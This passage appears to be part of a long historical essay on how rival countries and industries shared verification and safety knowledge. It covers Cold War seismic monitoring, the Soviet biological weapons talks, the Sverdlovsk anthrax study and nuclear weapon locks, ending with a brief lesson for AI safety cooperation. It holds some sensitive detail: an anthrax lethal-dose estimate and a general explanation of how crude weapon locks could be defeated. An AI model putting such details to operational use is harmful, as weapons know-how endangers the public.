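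The Soviet side kept control of what the instruments recorded. At first there were no nuclear explosions to record, because the Soviet Union had suspended its tests. The Americans studied background noise and how seismic waves travelled through the region, and one of them, Jon Berger, said they were very pleased with the data (*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. That September they and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) reports that the project, which ran until 1989, verified a single nuclear test.

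One American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times of a "strong suspicion" that the Soviet Union had motives "other than just scientific". The suspicion was surely right, since the Soviet government was campaigning for a test ban, and a decision prepared for its leaders in the summer of 1986 gave the agreement official support. But the motive did not affect the readings. The American recordings would have contradicted any Soviet official who exaggerated how well seismic waves travelled through Kazakhstan.

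### The official joint tests of 1988

The NRDC wanted to show that a new and much stricter ban was feasible. The two governments had the narrower problem of verifying the 150-kiloton limit they had signed but not ratified. In 1987, at both governments' request, specialists from the American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their solution, in which each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and both countries would measure both yields on the spot.

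The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. Besides seismometers, the teams used the hydrodynamic method, in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried close to the bomb, and the yield is calculated from how fast the cable shortens. This method requires far more access than the NRDC had, because the visitors must work beside the other country's device. The two countries ratified the treaty in December 1990, and its verification rules provide for both methods, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Some of the weapons scientists who met through the joint tests later took part in exchanges about warhead safety.

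The NRDC's private project probably made the official experiment easier for Moscow to accept and may have saved some time, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. By the time of the official experiment, American instruments had been running near Semipalatinsk for two years, so Soviet officials had some practice in admitting them. But the two governments would have had to settle their dispute over the treaty anyway, and they agreed at the Washington summit of December 1987 to hold the experiment.

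### The biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or produce biological weapons, but it set up no inspection body. The Soviet Union violated it from the beginning. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that five military facilities worked on the weapons, along with nearly 50 other institutes and plants under civilian cover. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Americans' partner in the talks, provided part of that cover.

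The National Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control ran the American side of the talks. Its biological group met Soviet counterparts in Moscow in October 1986, in Washington in May 1988, in London in April 1989, and in Moscow and Leningrad that October. The chairman, Joshua Lederberg, was a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had advised the US government while it negotiated the convention. Under the committee's rules, the two sides issued no joint documents and did not disclose the discussions publicly, but each could report to its own government (National Academy of Sciences, 1989).

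At the first meeting, the two delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower, according to the confidential minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1986). Y. A. Schvedkov, a Soviet political scientist, said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. John Steinbruner, a political scientist in the American delegation, called the problem "almost entirely in the future, if at all".

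Evgeniy Sverdlov, the biochemist who co-chaired the meeting, argued for personal contact. He said that if he were often in touch with the American biologist Alexander Rich and somebody accused Rich of developing biological weapons, he could discount the charge, but that without that acquaintance he could not evaluate it. Many people expect trust between scientists to work this way, but it works badly if the accusation is true, or if the scientist is honest but his government is not.

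Most of the Soviet delegates were probably honest. They told the Americans privately that officials had first briefed them on the subject shortly before the meeting. In private notes written two days after the visit, Lederberg (1986) observed that nearly all of them had little background in biological weapons. The most likely exceptions came from the armed forces. O. M. Lisov, of the Ministry of Defence, sat through the 1986 meeting looking dour and said nothing. But his post is weak evidence of what he knew. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains that a small group on the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, ran the military side of the programme.

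Yuri Ovchinnikov, who directed the institute where the delegations met, may have known more about the Soviet weapons programme than any of the delegates. He was abroad and had asked Sverdlov to co-chair in his place, but the Americans thanked him for his hospitality. Later histories of the programme identify him as the academician who persuaded the Soviet leadership in the early 1970s to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

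Foreign Ministry officials also attended and spoke favourably of stronger verification. It is unclear what they knew about the weapons programme, but at least one of their superiors knew a good deal by 1990. That year Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov brought the ministry a draft reply to an American and British protest. Alibekov was deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the programme. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

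In October 1989, Colonel K. Rayevskiy, a Soviet military delegate, objected to an American proposal to limit how much of each disease agent a country could keep for research. He calculated that it would permit 500 tons of anthrax, which he said was far too much. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Rayevskiy either did not know about the plant or was arguing for a limit that his own government was equipped to break.

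The talks also let the Soviet side ask for technology. The biologist A. D. Mirzabekov suggested in 1986 that Washington could start building confidence by relaxing its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology. Lederberg noted that his hosts were more interested in joint research than in arms control. Civilian scientists had good reasons to want joint research, but civilian institutes also served as cover for weapons work, so some of the benefit could have gone to the weapons program.

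The Americans tried to set an example by handing over published budgets and reports on their own defensive research, but an earlier deception may have undermined the effort. In the late 1960s the US government had run a covert disinformation campaign suggesting that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Soviet programme continued, whatever the civilian delegates made of Lederberg's documents.

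### The tainted-meat account

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The disease mainly affects livestock, but people can catch it by touching or eating infected animals or by breathing in the bacterium's spores. A military microbiology facility called Compound 19 stood near the affected district.

Émigré newspapers reported an accident there, and in March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that people had eaten infected meat sold in violation of veterinary rules. American intelligence analysts did not believe this, because they had found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and knew that the defence minister had visited the city.

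The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He doubted its case, much of which rested on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. His doubts probably grew when the US government accused Soviet allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that he helped to discredit. In 1986 he asked through the secretary-general of the Pugwash Conferences to meet Soviet experts on the epidemic, and that August he spent four days in Moscow with physicians who had dealt with it.

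One of them, Vladimir Nikiforov, gave the same account to Lederberg's group in October. He lectured for two hours, showed autopsy slides, and returned the next day with his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, to answer questions. Lederberg wrote afterwards that he had "very little doubt" they had treated an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the US government to keep citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation. But he said the medical testimony did not cover the military site, and he still wanted someone to inspect it. In November he sent his impressions to the general in charge of the US Army's medical research.

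In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues took the account to Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where more than 200 medical and arms control specialists heard it or took part in the discussions. Meselson described it in detail in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). According to the account, a plant outside the city had sold a 29-ton lot of contaminated bone meal as animal feed, and infected animals had been butchered for meat. Nearly a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, which had sold its staff meat from an infected carcass. Almost no children fell ill, reportedly because families kept scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work. Meselson judged the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

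American intelligence agencies remained unconvinced, and the government ignored Lederberg's advice. Still, the scientists had not been foolish. The doctors had treated real patients, their photographs of damaged intestines were genuine, and there were many cases at the ceramics factory. Advanced anthrax causes bleeding throughout the body however the patient caught it, so Meselson considered the intestinal and inhaled forms difficult or impossible to tell apart by symptoms alone. Lederberg did ask about the lungs, and Nikiforov answered that the autopsies had not shown the damage typical of inhaled anthrax, a claim that could have been disproved only by examining the tissue.

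Yampolskaya said she knew nothing about how the epidemic spread until she heard a colleague explain it to Meselson in August. A doctor in her position could describe her patients truthfully and still lend support to a false explanation of how they fell ill.

### The map that settled the question

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the epidemic. As president of Russia, he told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He blamed his predecessors but gave no details to support the admission, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

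Meselson finally got into the city in June 1992, and again in August 1993, with a team that included Yampolskaya. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but a member of parliament gave the team a list of 68 dead, compiled for the compensation that the Russian government had promised the victims' families in April 1992. The team compared it with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and hospital lists. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with nine survivors or their relatives, and with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, to find out where each patient had lived and worked.

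In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 (the same number by coincidence) and plotted where those people had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, making 60 of the 66.

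The date of the release was inferred from the cases of five army reservists, who lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, next to Compound 19, beginning on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of that day. The wind did not blow that way again before the first people fell ill, and it did so in fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of April. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther out on the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

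| | Soviet physicians, 1988 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 96 | 77 identified |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| Main route | Eating infected meat | Breathing in spores |
| Cases at the ceramics factory | Meat sold to workers | The factory lay downwind |
| First animal case | 29 March | 5 April, the earliest with a documented diagnosis |

The last row mattered because animals that died in March could not have caught anthrax from a cloud released in April. Some Soviet documents gave earlier dates, but the team found no proof that those animals had anthrax. Meanwhile, Russian pathologists who had kept autopsy material had published evidence that the human victims had inhaled the spores.

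The map was less informative about what Compound 19 had been doing. The team estimated the size of the release from deaths in the factory's pipe shop, where about 2 per cent of the workers died. They assumed that a dose of 8,000 spores kills half of those who inhale it, and that people's resistance varies widely, with each tenfold change in dose equal to 0.7 standard deviations. The cutoff for the most vulnerable 2 per cent is about 2.05 standard deviations below the median, or 2.9 tenfold steps (2.05 divided by 0.7). A dose that far below 8,000 is about nine spores. Using a model of how the cloud spread, the team then estimated a release of 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. Another published assumption gives an estimate 150 times larger, nearly a gram.

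A release that small might have come from permitted vaccine research. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate, and US intelligence analysts thought the facility must have released pounds of spores. According to Frontline, Alibekov, who defected in 1992, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. His testimony is better evidence of the site's purpose than the map is, though outsiders could not easily check it.

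### Why the two channels ended differently

The obvious explanation, which has a lot of truth to it, is that seismologists had instruments while biologists could only talk to each other. An underground explosion shakes the ground for thousands of miles, but a laboratory growing anthrax for weapons looks much like one growing it for vaccines. Lederberg warned the 1986 meeting that defining a violation might be even harder than verifying one.

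But the Soviet government decided where the instruments went and when they ran. It allowed American seismometers in while it was not testing, and had them switched off when it was. In biology, Sverdlov invited the Americans to his own laboratory, and the virologist S. G. Drozdov invited them to his polio institute, but nobody offered to show them Compound 19. In both fields the Soviet side welcomed checks where it had little to hide. The seismic project succeeded partly because an honest measurement of how waves travelled helped the Soviet campaign for a test ban, whereas an honest inspection of the main biological weapons sites could not have helped the Soviet government in 1986.

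The Sverdlovsk study also used very little equipment that was unavailable earlier. The weather records came from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, where American scientists could already have consulted them. In 1988 Meselson lacked a list of names and addresses, and permission to visit the people on it. He had even heard a useful clue, the cluster at the ceramics factory, from the people defending the meat account. The two cases differ more in access to evidence that the hosts had not selected than in instruments. Such evidence can come from a seismometer or from an interview with a widow.

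The biological talks arguably helped to open Soviet sites. In May 1988 the Soviet delegates toured the US Army's main laboratory for biological defence, and their chairman said he would try to arrange a visit in return. On 7 October 1989 the Americans set a precedent by becoming the first foreigners to enter the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, after the chief of the General Staff gave permission at the last minute. The visit revealed nothing about weapons. The director said that the institute did no classified work, and the visitors saw rather primitive laboratories and a 1.5-litre culture vessel.

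Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain. His information led to the official protest of May 1990, and in January 1991, 15 months after he defected, American and British government experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The scientists had not obtained this information or access in several years.

The talks more plausibly helped the Sverdlovsk investigation. Aleksei Yablokov, a Soviet delegate in 1988, became Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health and wrote the letters of introduction that Meselson's team carried. The virologist Alexis Shelokov, an American delegate at the same meeting, joined the team, as did Alexander Langmuir, who had attended as an observer. The *Science* article lists Yampolskaya as an author and Sverdlov in its acknowledgments. These acquaintances were useful once the Russian government allowed an investigation,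 but before that they had mostly helped the contaminated-meat explanation gain a respectful hearing.

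## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology between rivals, 1961 to 2007

Some of the weapons scientists who met through the joint nuclear tests of 1988 spent the next decade discussing how to keep warheads from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. The United States had told the Soviet Union about one such safeguard, a coded lock, a quarter-century earlier. China later asked for help with the lock, but the United States refused. Pakistan accepted American equipment for guarding its weapons but feared that anything more advanced would let the United States disable them.

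Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares these four relationships in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews. He thinks the results depended a great deal on the technology itself, though most people would probably attribute them to how well the governments got on. In his view, enemies who barely know each other can share a simple safety idea, but sharing a complex one takes years of technical work together. If that is right, rival experts need private contact to share complex safety methods but can share simple ones without it.

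### Locks, sensors and what they reveal

A nuclear weapon should work when the proper authority orders it and at no other time. The US Department of Defense distinguishes two kinds of use without such an order, inadvertent and unauthorised.

A permissive action link is a coded switch that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. Senior commanders control the number, so the soldiers who look after the weapon cannot fire it on their own, and neither can a thief. In the early 1960s the United States was deploying nuclear weapons among its European allies. The National Security Archive quotes American fears of "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy halted the deployments until there were plans for locks. In June 1962 his science adviser, Wiesner, set out a crash programme to fit them, recorded in the Executive Office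 of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It keeps the weapon from arming until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real flight, such as the long push of a rocket motor. Suppose a warhead falls five metres from a crane. It hits the ground at about 10 metres a second, so the impact, however violent, changes its speed by roughly that much. A rocket that accelerates at 30 metres per second squared for a minute changes its speed by 1,800 metres a second. A device that adds up acceleration over time, and waits for a total of 1,000, will therefore ignore the fall. It will also ignore nearly anything a thief could do to the warhead in a garage. (The numbers are invented, but the principle is real.)

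The first locks were fairly crude, and their weaknesses explain why the later ones became so sensitive. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and someone trying one every five seconds could get through them all in about 14 hours. If the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong guesses, the chance of guessing the code drops to one in a thousand. But a thief with tools may instead cut out the lock and join the wires behind it. To prevent this, designers have to bury the lock among parts that the weapon needs to work.

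How easily rivals can discuss a safety feature depends largely on where it sits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) lists the possible locations as inside the nuclear explosive package, elsewhere in the warhead, and outside the warhead, for example in its container. Features in the container are much easier to discuss than those in the explosive package. An engineer can explain a combination lock on the outside of a weapon without saying much about the weapon, but explaining a lock buried inside means explaining how the firing system fits together, and perhaps how to get around the lock. Sensing devices raise a similar problem, since the right threshold depends on how the missile flies.

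### Why complexity might matter

A government that is thinking about sharing a safety device with a rival worries that explaining the device might help the rival build better weapons, or help somebody defeat the same device in the government's own arsenal.

Neither worry matters much for a simple device such as a coded lock. Competent weapons engineers can design their own once they learn, from a speech or a conversation over dinner, that such a lock exists and roughly what it does.

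The recipient of a complex device needs more than a description, because much of the skill is tacit, such as a sense of which odd sensor readings are harmless. The device is also so closely tied to the warhead that specialists can hardly discuss it without touching on secrets. Ding argues that long technical cooperation helps with both problems, because the recipient learns by doing and the two sides get practice at discussing the device without disclosing secrets.

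One strength of the theory is that evidence could easily prove it wrong. It implies that bitter enemies can share simple safety technology, and that governments on decent terms will fail to share complex technology if their scientists have no prior relationship. The United States was the supplier in all four of Ding's cases, which makes them easier to compare. But there are only four, and they differ in many ways besides the complexity of the technology.

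### The Soviet Union hears about the locks

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. Soviet scientists also learned of them through the Pugwash conferences and a meeting in Chicago. The Americans asked for nothing in return. They gave away very little and stood to gain from a safer Soviet arsenal.

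The public speech makes it hard to tell from this episode how much private talks contribute. Anyone who read the speech could learn the most important fact, that the United States was putting coded locks on its weapons. The private meetings may still have let Soviet scientists ask questions and judge whether the Americans were serious.

The evidence that the Soviet Union adopted locks because of these disclosures is weak. The timing fits, and the idea was simple enough to copy. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control nuclear weapons tightly, and their engineers might have thought of locking a bomb on their own. A Soviet design document that mentioned the American locks would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

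Later recollections make a large effect look less likely. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gathered the memories of American and Russian participants in the later exchanges. His *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) quotes Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos. Ilkaev said that most Russian weapons specialists came to believe only after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 that safety required technical measures as well as organisational ones. He said the Americans were ahead in technical measures when the two sides met in 1992. If Soviet designers had eagerly taken up American safety ideas in the 1960s, they should have had less catching up to do.

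Russia probably had locks of some kind by then. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that in 1994 he and his Los Alamos colleagues suspected Russia had helped China with locks. Russia could hardly have done that without having locks itself. The American disclosures may have led Soviet designers to act a few years sooner, but nobody has shown by how much.

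### China asks for help

The Chinese request for locks came through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Agnew was the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site, in 1982 by Hecker's account. He went as a private citizen and said he answered very few of his hosts' questions about American weapons. He also pocketed some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos, which wanted to know how the ground at Lop Nur carried seismic waves. When he passed on the request, Department of Energy officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

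In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Only two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, were full-fledged Los Alamos weapons scientists. The other three had expertise in nuclear weapons but worked with American foreign intelligence. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew this and gave the group extraordinary access anyway. They seem to have accepted some intelligence collection to get the contacts they wanted.

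Those contacts grew quickly in 1994. A Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories in February, though the Department of Energy refused its request to see the Nevada test site in return for the Lop Nur visit. Hecker went to China in March and October. His main contact, the physicist Yang Fujia, warned him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing", because an official would have to deal with the military authorities in Beijing.

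Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China kept its weapons safe mostly through careful handling. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working together on the safety of the weapons themselves.

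The Chinese scientists were less forthcoming about their tests. During the October visit, they told the Americans that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, their organisation set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose 2025 book Hecker cites, says the device tested principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosives in a later test, in July 1996. The scientists' safety explanation was therefore partly true, but the visitors had no way to learn what else the tests were for.

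The State Department then confined the exchange to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and representatives of six government bodies supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The most important event was a week-long demonstration of equipment and methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998. It took place at a civilian institute, and by then the Americans had lost their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists.

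### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. A House committee under Christopher Cox, set up in 1998 to investigate the transfer of satellite and missile technology, also examined the case. The Cox Report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

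In April, a more careful assessment by a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It also advised the government to weigh the safety value of scientific contacts before abandoning them.

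The formal exchange can't have been the source of the informant's evidence, since its workshops began a year after he turned up. The dates don't rule out the earlier contacts as a source, because Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. But Hecker says that in nearly thirty years nobody has proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos. He isn't a neutral judge, since he helped create the exchange and ran the laboratory for most of the period in question.

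The report still led China to cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, the director of China's nuclear weapons programme, said contact could resume only if the Americans stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials would agree to the word "legal" but not to the claim of mutual benefit, and China never received the letter. Qian's stubbornness was partly personal. Chinese newspapers had repeated the charge that the country's weapons pioneers were thieves, and some pioneers found that their own relatives believed it.

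Civilian work recovered, and American laboratories helped to improve protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The two countries later set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. It is less certain how much of this reached Chinese weapons sites. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian specialists passed on what they had learned and that security improved greatly at all sites, but he admits that the Americans lost their direct view of the weapons complex in 1999. Official contact on nuclear security has since lapsed as well, though American and Chinese experts met unofficially at the training centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit.

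China may have gained more from watching how the American laboratories worked than from any particular safety method. Hecker thinks Chinese weapons scientists were more interested in how the Americans organised research and trained people than in American designs. The Chinese weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, with strong basic science and its own graduate school. This complicates Ding's argument, because people who work together long enough to pass on tacit knowledge about safety will probably also pass on tacit knowledge about running a weapons laboratory. Ending the exchange did not stop China from acquiring knowledge about running a laboratory, since it also learned from universities, returning scientists and published descriptions of American practice. Meanwhile, Chinese weapons institutes had started to cooperate with Russian ones, mostly on the science behind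 the weapons and much less on safety.

### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In the years that followed, the United States gave it a $100 million package of basic equipment to protect its arsenal. The package did not include advanced locks, and Pakistani officials were wary of American devices, which they feared might contain a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling a weapon from outside.

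The fear of a hidden code was reasonable, whether or not anyone in Washington planned to include one. A manufacturer who can build a lock that stops a weapon from firing without one code can also make it respond to a second code that the owner doesn't know about. The owner's engineers might find the second code by taking the lock apart, but only if they understood the device nearly as well as its makers did, and then they would hardly need to import it. Soviet designers didn't face this problem in the 1960s because the Americans had given them only an idea, and any lock based on it would be one they had built themselves.

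American and Pakistani specialists might have avoided the problem by designing a lock together. Ding argues that this did not happen because they had no record of technical cooperation to build on. The two governments also distrusted each other, and Pakistan had reason to keep the Americans away from its warheads, since an outsider who fits a lock inside a weapon learns how the weapon works and possibly where its owner keeps it.

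### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The Russian exchange grew out of a side conversation. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to discuss dismantling warheads, and Ilkaev suggested several topics the two sides might carefully discuss. Paul White of Los Alamos reported this to Washington and got no answer. With the State Department's approval, the American laboratories then began their own programme with money from Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons engineering laboratory in New Mexico. The first meeting was in Ekaterinburg in July 1993. White remembers the Russians shouting "Colleagues!" when the Americans reached the top of the stairs. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 projects under way for a total of $500,000.

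Government negotiators needed only three short rounds to finish the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which ministers signed in December 1994. White attributes the speed to the trust that the scientists had already built. Rodion Voznyuk, from a weapons institute in the Urals, said that the early workshops also let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk to Americans without breaking the rules.

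A scientist who explains why a subject is off limits may give away the secret. Ding describes how the two sides used "negative guidance", telling each other what to avoid or leave out without describing the design that made it sensitive. Soviet scientists had faced the same difficulty before the joint tests of 1988. They worried that the cables for measuring the explosion's yield would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the bomb. According to Evgeny Avrorin, who worked on the tests, they struggled at first even to state the problem without disclosing too much. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which nobody needed for measuring the yield, so the Americans could accept the filter without learning what information it removed.

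The most complex joint work was on systems to monitor warheads in storage or in transit. Russian institutes and companies developed AMIS, which monitored the condition of a warhead in its container, while Sandia developed the T-1. Each side tested the other's system. Andrey Sviridov, of the Moscow weapons institute VNIIA, told Hecker's roundtable that both worked and did much the same job. The partners then tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains with the Russian Defence Ministry directorate in charge of nuclear weapons. After the project ended, work continued on introducing some of the technology at the ministry's facilities.

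This is the best evidence in the four cases that complex safety technology came into use because rivals worked together. Its two weaknesses are that Sviridov was a participant and that AMIS was a Russian design. The Americans supplied support, testing and a system for comparison rather than a finished method, so "joint development" is probably a fairer description than "transfer".

One simpler exchange fits the theory less well. At a workshop in the closed Russian city of Sarov in June 2000, scientists from Lawrence Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, presented a way to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. The solvent was dimethyl sulfoxide, a common chemical. The Russian specialists said that the United States "has given us a gift", so the method was evidently new to them, but this does not prove that Russian plants adopted it. The workshop was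 the first formal exchange to take up the dismantling problems that the Russians had raised seven and a half years earlier. A chemist could have explained the method in a minute, but it concerned the inside of a warhead, and the two sides needed years of contact before they would hold the meeting. It seems that sensitivity can make a safety method hard to share even when the method is easy to understand.

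Money helped a good deal in drawing institutes into the exchanges. Yuri Barmakov, the director of VNIIA, said that his institute joined out of curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were a great help at the time. Voznyuk insisted that economics was not the main reason. Both may be right, since they worked at different institutes, but Barmakov's account is easier to believe because he had less to gain from it. He added that his institute became more interested in the technical problems once its finances improved, by which time the exchanges were already slowing down.

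The partners sometimes lost each other's goodwill. After one ministerial meeting, Russian officials believed that the United States would supply modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited it, and the disappointment lasted for years. Roger Hagengruber, who had started Sandia's programme, complained that companies and former officials exploited the work for personal gain, which made the Russian security service more suspicious. By 2003 both the funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. By 2007, where Ding's account of the case ends, little was left of the programme's early ambition.

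### Politics, law and the Soviet collapse

Ding's theory predicts the broad result in all four cases, but so do some less interesting explanations.

| Recipient | What it received | Technical contact beforehand | Relations with Washington | Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Slight | Hostile | No, the treaty dates from 1968 |
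| China, 1990–99 | Methods for protecting nuclear material | Growing until 1999 | Mixed, then bad | Doubtful |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Basic protective equipment | Slight | Wary | Arguably yes |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Joint work on monitoring and dismantling warheads | Considerable, from 1988 | Good, then cooler | Doubtful |

Legal barriers are the weakest explanation for the refusals. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire the bomb, and it counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967. Pakistan did not qualify, so lawyers could argue that better locks would help its programme. But China did qualify, having tested in 1964. The officials who turned down Agnew's request were either reading the treaty very cautiously or using it as a polite excuse. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, but it also applied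 to Russia, and the two governments negotiated an agreement to deal with it.

The collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of Russia's cooperation, because it left the weapons institutes short of money and gave Washington an urgent reason to worry about the safety of their warheads. It cannot explain all of it, because the 1988 tests had brought the scientists together before then. Pakistan also suggests that money was not enough by itself, since $100 million bought no cooperation on anything complicated.

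Political relations are the strongest alternative to Ding's explanation. They explain the first case poorly, because the Americans disclosed the locks just after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. In the other three cases, the effects of politics and technical contact are hard to separate, because governments decide how much contact scientists may have. Hecker and the Chinese scientists both wanted to discuss weapon safety, but the State Department kept the subject off the agenda before anyone could find out whether the technology was too complex to share.

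A better test would be a pair of countries with deep technical ties and worsening political relations, and the United States and Russia came close to that after 2003. Their joint work dwindled as official support did, despite a decade of trust between the scientists. This suggests that long contact makes it possible to share complex safety technology, but governments still decide whether it happens. Contact does appear to save time. When Washington was finally ready to negotiate in 1994, American and Russian scientists already knew what they wanted to do together and how to avoid each other's secrets.

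Ding extends the lesson to AI, where a government might likewise want to make a rival's systems safer without making them more powerful. On his theory, rivals could easily share a general safety idea, but sharing a method that depends on the inner workings of an advanced system would require much closer cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the same history of nuclear locks, suggesting that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead talk about risk management protocols or incident reporting. Such talks would give less away, but they would also provide little practice in technical work, which would be a handicap if the two countries ever needed to share something more complicated.

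## Safety exchange among competing companies before AI, 1979 to the 2010s

Weapons scientists needed government permission to discuss almost any subject, but companies in the same industry can usually contact each other directly, as the steel mills did when they traded know-how. Three American industries set up permanent arrangements for exchanging safety information in confidence, each after accidents that had frightened the public. Nuclear operators and airlines became much safer in the years that followed. Chemical companies held thousands of meetings under a programme called Responsible Care, but the best-known study of it found no sign that members cut their pollution faster than non-members.

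### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of what followed, presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' motive, since another bad accident would probably have turned the public against all of them, including those that ran their plants well.

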